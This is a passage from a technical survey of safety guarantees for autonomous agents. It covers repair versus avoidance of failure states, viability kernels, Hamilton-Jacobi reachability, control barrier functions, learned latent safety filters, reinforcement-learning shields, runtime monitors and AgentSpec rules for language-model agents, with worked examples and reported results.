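With k = 3, the bottom of the staircase is hopeless for the robot, so the top is too, which rules out the short route. The long route gives the starting state an estimate of 3. With k = 2, the robot would have no strategy. If people could also push it from the long route to the top of the staircase, no value of k would be enough, however long the pauses between pushes.

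Each estimate can rise only about k times, so the running time is at most proportional to k times the size of the input. Baral and colleagues got the idea from writing the problem as Horn clauses, rules of the form "if all these statements are true, so is that one". A computer can find the smallest solution to such rules in linear time. For two buffers with room for 30 objects each (961 states), a logic-programming solver took 18 seconds on a 2.53 GHz desktop computer to confirm that a strategy exists for k = 65.

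The problem becomes much harder if the designer describes states by variables instead of listing them. These are the results when k is part of the input:

| Outside events | Agent's actions | States listed | States described by variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| possible | deterministic or not | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| none | nondeterministic | P-complete | EXP-complete |
| none | deterministic | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |

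Without outside events, a small fixed k makes the problem easier, and with variables it is then only co-NP-complete. With outside events, the problem keeps its full difficulty even when k = 1, actions are deterministic and there is only one kind of outside event, because outside events can link many one-step repairs into one long and difficult game.

### Systems that recover from any state

Edsger Dijkstra introduced a similar idea for networks of machines in 1974. As Baral and colleagues restate it, each machine sees only its own state and the states of its neighbours, and a central scheduler selects the next machine to move from those that can. Some states of the whole network are *legitimate*, and every move from a legitimate state leads to another legitimate state. The network is *self-stabilising* if it reaches a legitimate state after finitely many moves, whatever state it starts in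 and whichever machines the scheduler selects.

For example, suppose three machines in a ring take turns to write to a file. Each holds the number 0, 1 or 2. The first machine has the turn when its number equals the third machine's, and it ends its turn by adding 1 to its number, or by going back to 0 if the number is 2. Each of the other two has the turn when its number differs from the previous machine's, and it ends its turn by copying that machine's number. If all three start at 0, the turn passes round the ring, and exactly one machine has it at any time.

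If a fault changes the numbers to 0, 1, 2, the second and third machines both have the turn. As soon as either moves, only one machine has the turn, and this remains so until the next fault. The ring recovers without any machine detecting the fault. But the second and third machines could both write to the file before the ring recovers, so self-stabilisation does not guarantee that two machines never write at once.

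Baral and colleagues consider self-stabilisation essentially the same as maintainability for a single agent that sees the whole state, provided k has no fixed limit and any state may be the starting state. Faults do not need separate treatment, because the state a fault leaves the network in is just another starting state. The main practical difference is that self-stabilisation researchers usually invent a protocol and then prove that it works, whereas the algorithm constructs the strategy. The algorithm cannot yet do this for a network like the ring, where each machine sees only part of the state, because its strategies depend on the whole state.

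### Maintenance goals in belief-desire-intention agents

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program organised around its beliefs about the world, the goals it would like to reach, and the goals it has adopted along with plans for reaching them. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) gives the example of a Mars rover that should always have enough charge to return to its base. The rover monitors this condition, tries to prevent it from failing, and acts to restore it if it fails. *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues) explains that an agent keeps such a goal even while the condition holds, and may never drop it.

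A *reactive* maintenance goal triggers a recovery plan after the condition has failed, while a *proactive* one lets the agent act earlier, when it predicts a failure. In *On proactivity and maintenance goals*, Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006) developed a method of each kind and a rover scenario for testing them. In *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used that scenario to compare both methods with their own scheduler, which simulates actions in many possible orders before choosing the next one.

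The rover moves on a 20 × 20 grid. Its battery holds 40 units, and each move uses one unit. It starts at a depot in the centre, where it can recharge, and has to visit up to 15 random locations. The reactive goal is to keep the battery above 20 units. The proactive goal is to keep it above the number of moves needed to return to the depot. Wu and colleagues averaged the results over 100 runs.

All the methods visited every location, so the comparison concerns only battery use. The reactive method of Duff and colleagues used the most. Their proactive method used less because it recharged first whenever it predicted the battery would run low on the way to the next location. The new scheduler used less than either, even with reactive goals, and its lead over the older proactive method grew with the number of locations. It used the least with proactive goals. Planning the visits well therefore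 saved more battery than predicting breaches. Every move used exactly one unit, so the experiment could not show what happens when predictions are wrong.

The reactive limit is as high as 20 units because the farthest cell is about 20 moves from the depot. A rover that turns back at 20 units can therefore get home from anywhere. By restoring the condition "above 20 units" after each breach, it avoids the failure that matters, an empty battery far from the depot. Turning back at 20 units wastes power when the rover is close to the depot, but it doesn't require any predictions.

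Prediction is more valuable when failures do lasting damage. In *Improving plan execution robustness through capability aware maintenance of plans*, White, Tate and Rovatsos (2017) study agents that change a threatened plan before it fails, because a failure can make both recovery and later goals harder to achieve. White (2017) found that such agents did better than reactive ones mainly where failures could have debilitating consequences.

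Most BDI systems treat a goal as either complete or incomplete, which doesn't suit a goal that has no end. Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, in *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals*, estimate progress from the share of the goal's effects that are currently true and from how far the agent is through its recovery or preventive plan. Harland and colleagues also predict breaches by estimating resource use. If the rover's planned trips would together drain the battery, it may be able to find a subset that wouldn't and suspend the rest.

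### When repair can replace avoidance

Repairing a broken condition is an acceptable substitute for avoiding the break only if the agent can recover from every state the break may lead to, including states it may reach if something interrupts the repair. The harm done before the repair is complete must also be tolerable.

Outside events can keep restarting the count, so k alone does not limit that harm. If an outside event occurs with probability 0.1 at each step, independently of the others, an agent with k = 6 needs at most about 9 steps on average to return to D. With k = 50, the bound on that average is about 1,900 steps. Designers need to know how often outside events occur before they can judge whether a given k is good enough. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of breaches, and it allows the agent to cause them.

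Whether a failure is reversible can also depend on what the state records. In the file example, the agent can leave e3, where the file is open for reading and writing at once, by closing the file. In the model this is a complete repair, even though the other program may already have read a half-written record and acted on it, which closing the file does not undo. If the state recorded whether anyone had read a bad record, the designer would see that the damage was permanent. Similarly, an agent can close a leak but cannot make people forget the secret.

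Many systems need both kinds of guarantee. For the reactor whose temperature may briefly rise to 310 °C after a pump failure, the designer can require a return to 300 °C or below within k undisturbed steps and also forbid a meltdown. The algorithm can enforce both if the designer marks every meltdown state as hopeless from the start. The agent will then avoid any repair during which its own action or an outside event could cause a meltdown, even if that repair would be the quickest.

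## Failure sets in systems with continuous states

The algorithms for avoidance and repair go through the states one at a time. A temperature, position or speed can take infinitely many values, so nobody can list the states of a system that has them or write out a table of possible next states. Control engineers use a differential equation instead:

ẋ = f(x, u, d)

The state x is a list of numbers, such as a position and a speed, and ẋ is its rate of change. The agent chooses the action u, and the environment chooses the disturbance d, which may represent wind, a slippery road or a worn part. The designer sets bounds on d, and the environment may pick any value within them at every moment. These bounds replace the set of next states that τ returns. Bounds that are too narrow leave out disturbances that can occur, which causes the same problem as a move missing from the table.

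### When a braking car is already lost

Suppose a car is s metres from an obstacle and moving towards it at v metres per second. The agent sets the brake u anywhere from 0 (coasting) to 1 (full braking). The environment sets d, the deceleration that full braking produces. While the car is moving,

ṡ = −v and v̇ = −u·d

The car fails if s falls below 0. Under full braking it stops after v/d seconds, at an average speed of v/2, so it needs v²/(2d) metres. At 20 m/s with d = 8 m/s², this distance is 25 m. If a disturbance can cut d to 6 m/s², the car needs about 33 m.

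A car 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s is therefore safe in the first model, where it can stop with 5 m to spare. In the second model, if the brakes stay at their weakest, the car hits the obstacle whatever the agent does. Even under full braking, it hits after about 2.3 seconds, at 6.3 m/s. The car's starting state in the second model is therefore like the reactor at level 3, outside both the failure set and the winning region.

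If d can be anything from 6 to 8, the winning region is

W = {(s, v) : s ≥ v²/12}

The proof has two halves, as in the finite case. If s is less than v²/12, the environment can hold d at 6, and then even full braking doesn't stop the car in time. For the other half, let h = s − v²/12, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop with the weakest brakes. Its rate of change is

ḣ = −v + v·u·d/6 = v(u·d/6 − 1)

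When u = 1 and d is at least 6, this is never negative. So an agent that brakes fully whenever h reaches 0 keeps h, and therefore s, from falling below 0.

The permissive strategy allows any brake setting while h is positive and only full braking when h is 0. A real controller also needs a margin because it acts at intervals. If it chooses a new action every 0.1 seconds, a car coasting at 20 m/s covers 2 m between choices, so the controller has to brake while the car is still at least 35.3 m away.

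### The viability kernel

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin studied such regions in his viability theory. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), which applies the theory to ecosystems, takes the term *viability kernel* from his 1991 work. Let K be the set of all states outside B. The viability kernel of K is the set of starting states from which some choice of actions keeps the system in K forever.

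This definition does not include an opponent. When there are disturbances, the corresponding set is the *discriminating kernel*, the set of states from which the agent can stay in K despite the disturbances. For the car with d fixed at 8, the viability kernel is s ≥ v²/16. If d can vary between 6 and 8, the discriminating kernel is s ≥ v²/12. The car at 30 m is in the viability kernel but not in the discriminating kernel.

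A *viability domain* is a set within K in which the agent can always remain. The kernel is the largest viability domain and is again the greatest fixed point, but the backward algorithm may never reach it. Suppose a reactor's temperature is x degrees from its target. Left alone, the deviation grows by x degrees per minute, and the agent can change that rate by at most 1 degree per minute by heating or cooling. The reactor fails if x goes above 2 or below −2. The agent can hold x steady at any value from −1 to 1, so that interval is the kernel.

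The states from which the agent can survive for T minutes run from −(1 + e^(−T)) to 1 + e^(−T). This range shrinks towards the kernel as T grows but never equals it. A designer who stops the calculation after five minutes of simulated time would count a deviation of 1.005 as safe, although the agent cannot avoid eventual failure from there. Underestimating the kernel is harmless, because any viability domain, however small, contains only winning states.

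To solve the game on a computer, the designer usually has to divide the space into a grid, and rounding to the grid can make a lost state look winning. On a grid with steps of 1 m and 1 m/s, a car recorded at 34 m and 20 m/s appears to be winning, but it may actually be at 33.5 m and 20.5 m/s, where it needs 35 m to stop. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) solves this by treating the rounding as another disturbance, so that if a grid point is winning, every state in its cell is too. The added disturbance shrinks to zero as the grid becomes finer.

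### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A kernel only separates winning states from losing ones, while Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also calculates by how much the agent wins or loses. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as turning a "game of kind", which has a yes-or-no outcome, into a "game of degree", which has a numerical one.

The designer chooses a margin function ℓ(x) that is positive outside B and negative inside it, usually the signed distance to the edge of B. The value V(x, T) is the smallest margin that occurs during the next T seconds, starting from x, if the agent tries to maximize this minimum and the environment tries to minimize it. If V is negative, the environment can force a failure within T seconds.

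With no time left, V(x, 0) = ℓ(x). For longer periods, V satisfies

∂V/∂T = min{0, max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)}

The gradient ∇V gives how V changes with each component of the state, so its dot product with f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The agent picks u to maximize this rate, and the environment picks d to minimize it. The outer minimum with 0 prevents V from rising as T grows, because a longer period cannot undo an earlier failure.

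For the car, let ℓ = s. Once T is long enough for the car to stop, V = s − v²/12, which is the function h from before. Its gradient is (1, −v/6), and the dot product with f is v(u·d/6 − 1). With the best brake setting, 1, and the worst disturbance, 6, this product is 0, so V no longer changes with T. At 30 m and 20 m/s, V is −3.3, so the car is 3.3 m short of the distance it needs to stop.

In the equation, the environment picks d after the agent has picked u, so it can respond to the agent's current action but not to future ones. Bansal and colleagues explain that a real disturbance need not react to anything; the assumption covers the possibility that the disturbance happens to be the worst one for the chosen action. This assumption makes no difference to the car, since weak brakes are the worst case at any setting, but it decides the outcome in the tank with two relief valves.

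Other definitions give the agent the advantage. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) defines the discriminating kernel by requiring that, for every disturbance over time, some sequence of inputs keep the state in K. Taken literally, this lets the agent choose its actions knowing the whole future disturbance, so the tank would count as safe.

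The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the usual programs calculate V at every point of a grid. With 100 points per dimension, the car needs 10,000 values, a system with six dimensions needs a trillion, and one with ten needs 10^20. Some systems split into smaller parts that a program can solve separately, and Bansal and colleagues report results for a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. *DeepReach* (2020) replaces the grid with a neural network that approximates V, which makes more dimensions feasible but introduces approximation errors.

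### Control barrier functions

Engineers can avoid calculating the whole winning region if they can find one set that the agent is able to stay in. A *control barrier function* h describes such a set, C, as the states where h(x) ≥ 0. C must not overlap with B, and at every state in C some action must satisfy

ḣ ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive number that the designer chooses. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of h on the right.) The inequality lets h fall quickly when it is large but not at all when it is 0. If the agent always obeys it, h never drops below h(0)·e^(−κt), so a run that starts in C stays there.

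This leads to a simple way to correct another controller. At each step, a program takes the action u* which that controller proposes and solves

minimise (u − u*)² subject to ḣ ≥ −κh

*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) develops this method. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, a computer is fast enough to solve the problem at every step.

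With h = s − v²/12 for the car, the constraint becomes u ≥ 1 − κh/v in the worst case. If the proposed brake setting is below this limit, the program raises it to the limit. With κ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, the program intervenes only within 53.3 m of the obstacle. It requires at least half braking at 43.3 m and full braking at 33.3 m. With κ = 5, it does nothing until 37.3 m and then brakes much more abruptly.

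The hard part is finding a valid h. The distance s is a poor choice because ṡ = −v whatever the brake setting, so at 1 m and 20 m/s no action satisfies the inequality unless κ is at least 20. The function s − v²/16 is valid if full braking always gives 8 m/s². If it can give only 6, a car that starts at the edge of the set, 25 m away at 20 m/s, needs another 8.3 m to stop. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system with disturbances stays in a somewhat larger set. That helps only if the larger set also contains no failures.

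A cautious designer might choose s − v²/6, which assumes braking at only 3 m/s². It is valid, but at 20 m/s it puts the edge of the set at 67 m, twice the necessary distance. The value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids this excess because it describes the whole winning region, but computing it brings back the curse of dimensionality.

### Learning the failure set from images

Both methods need numbers that describe the state, equations for how it changes, and a formula for the failure set. An engineer has none of these for a robot that must not spill an open bag of sweets. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how to learn all three from recorded camera images and actions.

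Their system has three learned parts:

1. A *world model* compresses the images into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how the robot's actions will change it.
2. A classifier, trained on images that people or a simulator have labelled as safe or failed, provides the margin ℓ.
3. A neural network learns the value function by trial and error inside the world model, together with a fallback policy that chooses the safest action.

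The value function satisfies a step-by-step version of the earlier equation:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over u of V(z′)}

where z′ is the predicted next latent state. (If the prediction is random, its average value replaces V(z′), and a discount factor helps the training converge.) During operation, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If the predicted value is at or below a small threshold, the fallback policy takes over.

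They first tested the method on a simulated car whose winning region they could calculate exactly. Out of 250 starting positions where a perfect controller stays safe, the fallback policy that used images avoided the obstacle from 240, and a policy learned from the true position and heading avoided it from 246.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others, which it was allowed to touch and tilt but not topple. In one recorded failure, the value function became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen. The table gives the results of 50 trials for each method. The risk filter estimates the chance of a failure and intervenes when that estimate exceeds a set limit.

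| Method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Learned value function | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The system for the bag of sweets learned from 1,300 recordings, 150 of which were demonstrations that ended in a spill. A deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter. Three of those four spills were of a single sweet. The filter also worked on bags of other colours but failed on two kinds of M&M's, which came in a stiffer bag.

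A method that lets a block topple in one trial out of five is far from a winning strategy. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that it has no formal guarantee, because each of its three learned parts may be wrong. For the finite reactor, an engineer could check that {0, 1, 2} was closed without trusting the program that found it, but no comparable check exists here. Even a perfectly trained value function would guarantee safety only in the world as the model represents it.

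A classifier trained on the yes-or-no labels also tends to jump from one extreme to the other at the edge of the failure set, so the value function hardly changes until a failure is close. This undoes much of the move from a game of kind to a game of degree, and a barrier inequality based on such a function cannot distinguish slightly risky actions from safe ones. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, penalise steep changes in the classifier and train the value function on the actions of both the task controller and the fallback policy. With corrections based on this function, a real robot arm completed its task safely 80 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent with a filter that switches to the fallback policy.

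### When the learned model is wrong

Gaps in a world model's training data can make the computed winning region too small or too large. When Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained their car's model on data without right turns, the filter wrongly treated states as lost if only a right turn could save the car. That error is cautious. It is more dangerous for the model to lack a way to fail. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the training data never showed a car entering one of two forbidden regions, and the model predicted that a car there would jump to a safe place.

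Seo and colleagues add unfamiliar situations to the failure set. They train several networks to predict the next latent state, and they count a situation as a failure when the predictions differ widely. The agent then avoids situations that the model cannot predict. Listing only the permitted states has a similar effect, because it forbids all others by default.

The networks' predictions can also agree but be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement stayed low until the car crashed. Their own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then acts on the lowest value within that radius. This again assumes the worst-case disturbance, with bounds based on observed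 errors.

They tested each of four filters on 120 recorded movements of a real robot arm throwing a tomato into a bin. When the images reached the world model late, their filter prevented at least twice as many of the recorded failures as any other. But when they disturbed the world model in a simulated task, the method of Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures, though it often left the task unfinished.

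Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the limit is loose. With their settings for the real robot, a ten-second run has 150 steps. Under the theorem, in at least 75 percent of runs, the error exceeds the radius on no more than about 56 percent of the steps. A single step above the radius can cause a failure, and Cao and Bansal say that the method provides no formal safety guarantee.

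### What the latent state leaves out

Even with an accurate value function, the filter cannot distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one if the encoder gives both the same latent state. It has to treat them alike, just as the reactor's operator had to treat levels 0 and 1 alike when the sensor showed only "low".

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, group similar latent states and actions into cells and measure the *overlap*, the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of the safe actions to refuse every unsafe action in the data.

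They compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block that was visible only in the camera image. Each design's filter gives every action a danger score and rejects any that score above a threshold. They set the threshold at the 11th lowest score among 598 unsafe actions not used in training. If a new unsafe action comes from the same distribution, the filter has at most an 11/599 chance of accepting it, or just under 2 percent.

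| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions due to the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on an unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72 percent of its goals, but 48 percent of all episodes ended in a collision, compared with about 7 percent with the separate encoder. The other two designs had even fewer collisions, mainly because they often stopped the ball altogether.

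All three filters accepted about 2 percent of unsafe actions overall, but the first accepted 15 percent of those that were unsafe because of the block. Its latent state did not contain the block's position, but it accepted so few of the actions that were unsafe because of walls that its overall rate stayed near 2 percent. The threshold was also set using random actions, so the 2 percent limit may not hold for a planner, which may propose different ones. Even where the limit holds, it applies to each unsafe proposal, so the risk accumulates over a long run.

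## Keeping learned agents out of failure states

Filters that learn a failure set from camera images have no formal guarantee, because any of their learned parts may be wrong. If a designer can list the states that matter for safety, an agent can have a guarantee even when it is a neural network that nobody fully understands.

Many such agents learn by reinforcement. They try actions, receive rewards, and come to prefer the actions that earned the most. Nothing in this process keeps the agent out of a failure set B. An agent rewarded for running the reactor has to cause meltdowns to learn that running at level 2 is dangerous, and if the reactor responds mildly during training, the agent may never learn it. If an action causes a failure once in a thousand uses, an agent that tries it 500 times has about a 61 percent chance of never seeing a failure. Penalties and limits on expected cost don't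 solve this, because the agent has to estimate the danger from the same experience.

A shield restricts the agent's actions from outside. The designer models the part of the environment that matters for safety, solves the avoidance game, and lets the agent take only actions in the permissive strategy. From the first step of training, a shield would let the reactor's agent try both actions at level 0 but only cooling at levels 1 and 2.

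### From a requirement to a shield

Bloem and others proposed shields for conventional systems in 2015. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted shields to agents that learn. One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy, but it has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

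An open valve lets 1 to 2 litres per second into the tank, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. For safety, the tank must never run dry or overflow. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

The designer writes the requirement as one automaton and the possible water levels as another, and together they form a game with 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because six litres may flow in before the agent can close it again. At low levels, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since three could drain away before the agent may reopen it. Neither limit appears in the requirement. The game leaves out the heater's energy use, so the shield stays small however complicated the heater is.

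A shield can act at either of two points:

- A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice.
- A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is not permitted.

A preemptive shield requires an agent that can choose from a changing list of actions. A post-posed shield also works with a finished agent that can't be modified, but during training the designer has to decide what the agent should learn when the shield replaces its action. The agent can receive either a penalty for the action it proposed or the reward earned by the replacement. The second option doesn't discourage the agent from proposing forbidden actions, because they earn the same reward as the safe actions that replace them. Penalties don't guarantee that the agent will stop either, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

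### What the shield guarantees

No run of a shielded agent enters B, during training or afterwards, if these conditions hold:

- The run starts in the winning region.
- The model includes every response that the real environment can give. It may also include responses that never occur.
- The shield receives correct information about the states in the model.
- Every action passes through the shield, and the agent cannot alter it.

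The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent learns or how good it is. It also doesn't cover whether the agent achieves its goal.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, failure would then have positive probability whatever the agent did later. The action may be safe in the real environment, so a shield built from a coarse model can reduce the agent's reward by blocking actions unnecessarily. If the tank's designer knew only that at most 10 litres per second could flow in, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve whenever the tank held more than 69 litres.

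The condition on the model is the hardest to meet. The shield has to work only in environments that fit the model, so in this construction the agent wins the game as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. The shield then permits every action. If the water rose faster than the model allows, the tank would lose its protection just when it might need it. A designer would at least want an alarm and a cautious fallback for that case.

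Learning algorithms that converge in ordinary environments also converge with a shield, as long as the agent can observe the shield's state and the shield chooses replacement actions with fixed probabilities.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. The shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute. The car had to learn to drive around a block. Without a shield it was still crashing at the end of training, while with one it never crashed and learned faster. In the tank, agents found the best strategy with or without a shield, but sooner with one.

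In *Seaquest*, the shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, and the agent's performance didn't change. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. In the larger grid world, only one agent found the best route. It ranked three actions at each step, the shield took the highest-ranked action that was permitted, and the agent received no penalty for corrections. Agents that were penalized or proposed a single action learned worse routes.

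These tasks were small, and the experimenters had an exact model of the grid worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically from the simulator, which removes some of the work. Its test tasks include a slippery cliff above lava and a grid with an adversary that tries to catch the agent. The method suits environments whose rules already exist as a program, but a physical plant rarely has such a program.

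### Shields that tolerate some risk

If every action carries a tiny risk, the winning region is empty and the designer has to accept some probability of failure. An early solution, the *δ-shield*, compares the risk of each action with that of the safest one and blocks the action if the ratio is too large. Because it judges each step separately, small increases in risk can add up to any total. It also blocks every risky action wherever the safest action has no risk.

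Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no choice of formula removes this difficulty in every environment. A shield for ordinary avoidance can prevent every failure without interfering with any safe agent. But when the goal is to keep the probability of failure within a limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with some agents that already meet it.

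Their proof uses an environment with five states, which could describe a drone. The wind carries the drone north or south with equal probability. On each side, the drone can take a safe route or a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The limit on crashes is 50 percent. An agent that takes the shortcut on only one side crashes half the time, which is within the limit, but one that takes the shortcut whichever way the wind blows always crashes.

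Suppose the drone is in the north and the agent chooses the shortcut. The shield cannot observe what the agent would have done in the south. If it blocks the shortcut, it interferes with an agent that takes only the northern one and so stays within the limit. If it allows the shortcut, it has to block the southern one, which interferes with an agent that takes only that one.

Heck and colleagues therefore look for safe shields that cannot permit any more agents without becoming unsafe. Their *online shield* approaches such a shield over time. It starts by permitting only the safest actions. After each episode, it permits choices it had blocked, provided that even the riskiest agent it would then permit stays within the limit.

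The update has to wait until the episode ends. If it happened during a flight, a drone carried north or south would get permission to take the shortcut on that side, and would crash either way.

The table gives results for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety. Each entry is the probability of failure, followed in brackets by the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The δ-shield here is a variant that limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio.

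| Task | Limit | No shield | Safest actions only | δ-shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 10% | 12.5% | 0% (2%) | 0% (2%) | 10.0% (20%) |
| Battery management | 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (100%) | 4.7% (84%) |
| Drone delivery, small map | 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 16.0% (54%) |
| Drone delivery, large map | 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 19.7% (73%) |

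On the large map, the δ-shield permitted more choices than the online shield and caused fewer crashes, but in two other tasks it let the agent exceed the limit. The online shield handled 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the shield that permits only the safest actions.

All these shields need to know the probability of each result of an action. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities by running a simulator many times for each state and action. They then calculate an interval that very probably contains the true probability of each result. For example, if 10 trials out of 1,000 end in a failure, a 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. The shield assumes that an opponent may choose any probabilities within the intervals, and that chance then determines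 the result.

Their shield also gives the agent a risk allowance, which it divides among the possible next states before it learns which one occurs. The worst-case average of the new allowances must not exceed the current allowance. Under mild conditions, this shield keeps every agent within the limit and still permits every strategy that is safe for all probabilities in the intervals.

This does not contradict the impossibility proof, because the agent here has to reveal more. The drone's agent must state before take-off whether it will use its allowance in the north or in the south, which gives the shield the information it lacked in the proof.

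Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and *Pac-Man*. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action and set the overall confidence at 95 percent. Their shields met the required level of safety. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned high rewards, but they frequently fell short of that level when the number of samples was small or moderate.

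Agents earned less reward under the cautious shields when there were few samples, and in one version of *Pac-Man* the intervals were at first too wide to construct any shield. With more samples, rewards came close to those under a shield built from the true probabilities. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated for three training runs, so the main evidence that failures stay rare is the proof.

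Sampling doesn't fully solve the problem of the missing move, because no number of trials can show that a response is impossible. The usual remedy is to assume that every possible response has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1 percent, 300 trials of an action in a given state miss a given response about 5 percent of the time. If it is one in a million, the same confidence takes about three million trials of each action in each state. The trials also have to happen in a simulator, because running them on a real reactor would mean operating it at level 4.

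An agent could collect the data while it works, but when a shield blocks an action, the agent can't learn about that action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continuously updates its shield from the agent's experience and faces this trade-off between safety and exploration.

Researchers have also built shields for agents that see only part of the state. The natural way to build one is to solve the avoidance game on belief states. With the reactor's low/high sensor, such a shield would let any agent, however well trained, run the plant only once, so a better sensor for the shield would help more than a better agent. *Seaquest* was an easy case because the shield could read the simulator's state.

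### Stopping, replacing and delaying actions

A simpler form of protection watches a program and stops it just before it breaks a rule. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons:

1. The monitor sees one run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares different runs.
2. It cannot see the future. If a run has broken the rule so far, the monitor has to stop it even if a later step would repair the damage, because the program might end before that step.
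3. If it rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps.

For example, once a customer has paid, a monitor can block every action by the shop except delivering the goods, but it cannot make the shop deliver, because the shop can do nothing.

Such a monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, it cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a printer, because time keeps passing after it stops the program. It can enforce a limit of ten program steps, because a stopped program takes no more steps.

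The reactor is like the clock because stopping its control program doesn't stop the heat. A monitor that can only stop the program leaves the reactor without cooling. A shield avoids this by intervening earlier and replacing the forbidden action with a safe one.

For the programs Schneider studied, a monitor that replaces a forbidden step can enforce essentially the same rules as one that stops the program. A monitor that can also hold an action back and insert it later can enforce more. It could keep each payment pending until the shop delivers, and then let both go through. If the shop never delivers, no payment is made. This enforces the rule that a delivery eventually follows every payment, which is not a safety property. The method works only if the shop is willing to deliver before it is paid.

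### Rules for agents that use language models

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions such as running code, sending an email or transferring money. Nobody can list all the possible states of an office network and its users, so the usual safeguard is a separate program that checks a set of rules while the agent works.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules, each of which has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, a user has asked the agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The trigger is any attempted transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation. If Bob is the user's son, the transfer goes ahead without confirmation. If the agent has picked another Bob who is not a family member, the user can cancel the transfer when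 asked.

A rule can also respond by stopping the agent, performing a set action, or having a language model re-examine the situation. The last option is the weakest because it relies on the same kind of judgement the rule is supposed to check.

AgentSpec adds only milliseconds to the agent's work. Wang and colleagues tested it with their own rules and with rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote:

| Domain | Result with the researchers' rules | Result with o1's rules |
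|---|---|---|
| Running code | stopped over 90% of unsafe executions | detected 87% of risky code |
| Robots near hazards such as fire | eliminated all hazardous actions | 96% precision, 71% recall |
| Driving | no traffic violations in the tests | prevented violations in 5 of 8 scenarios |

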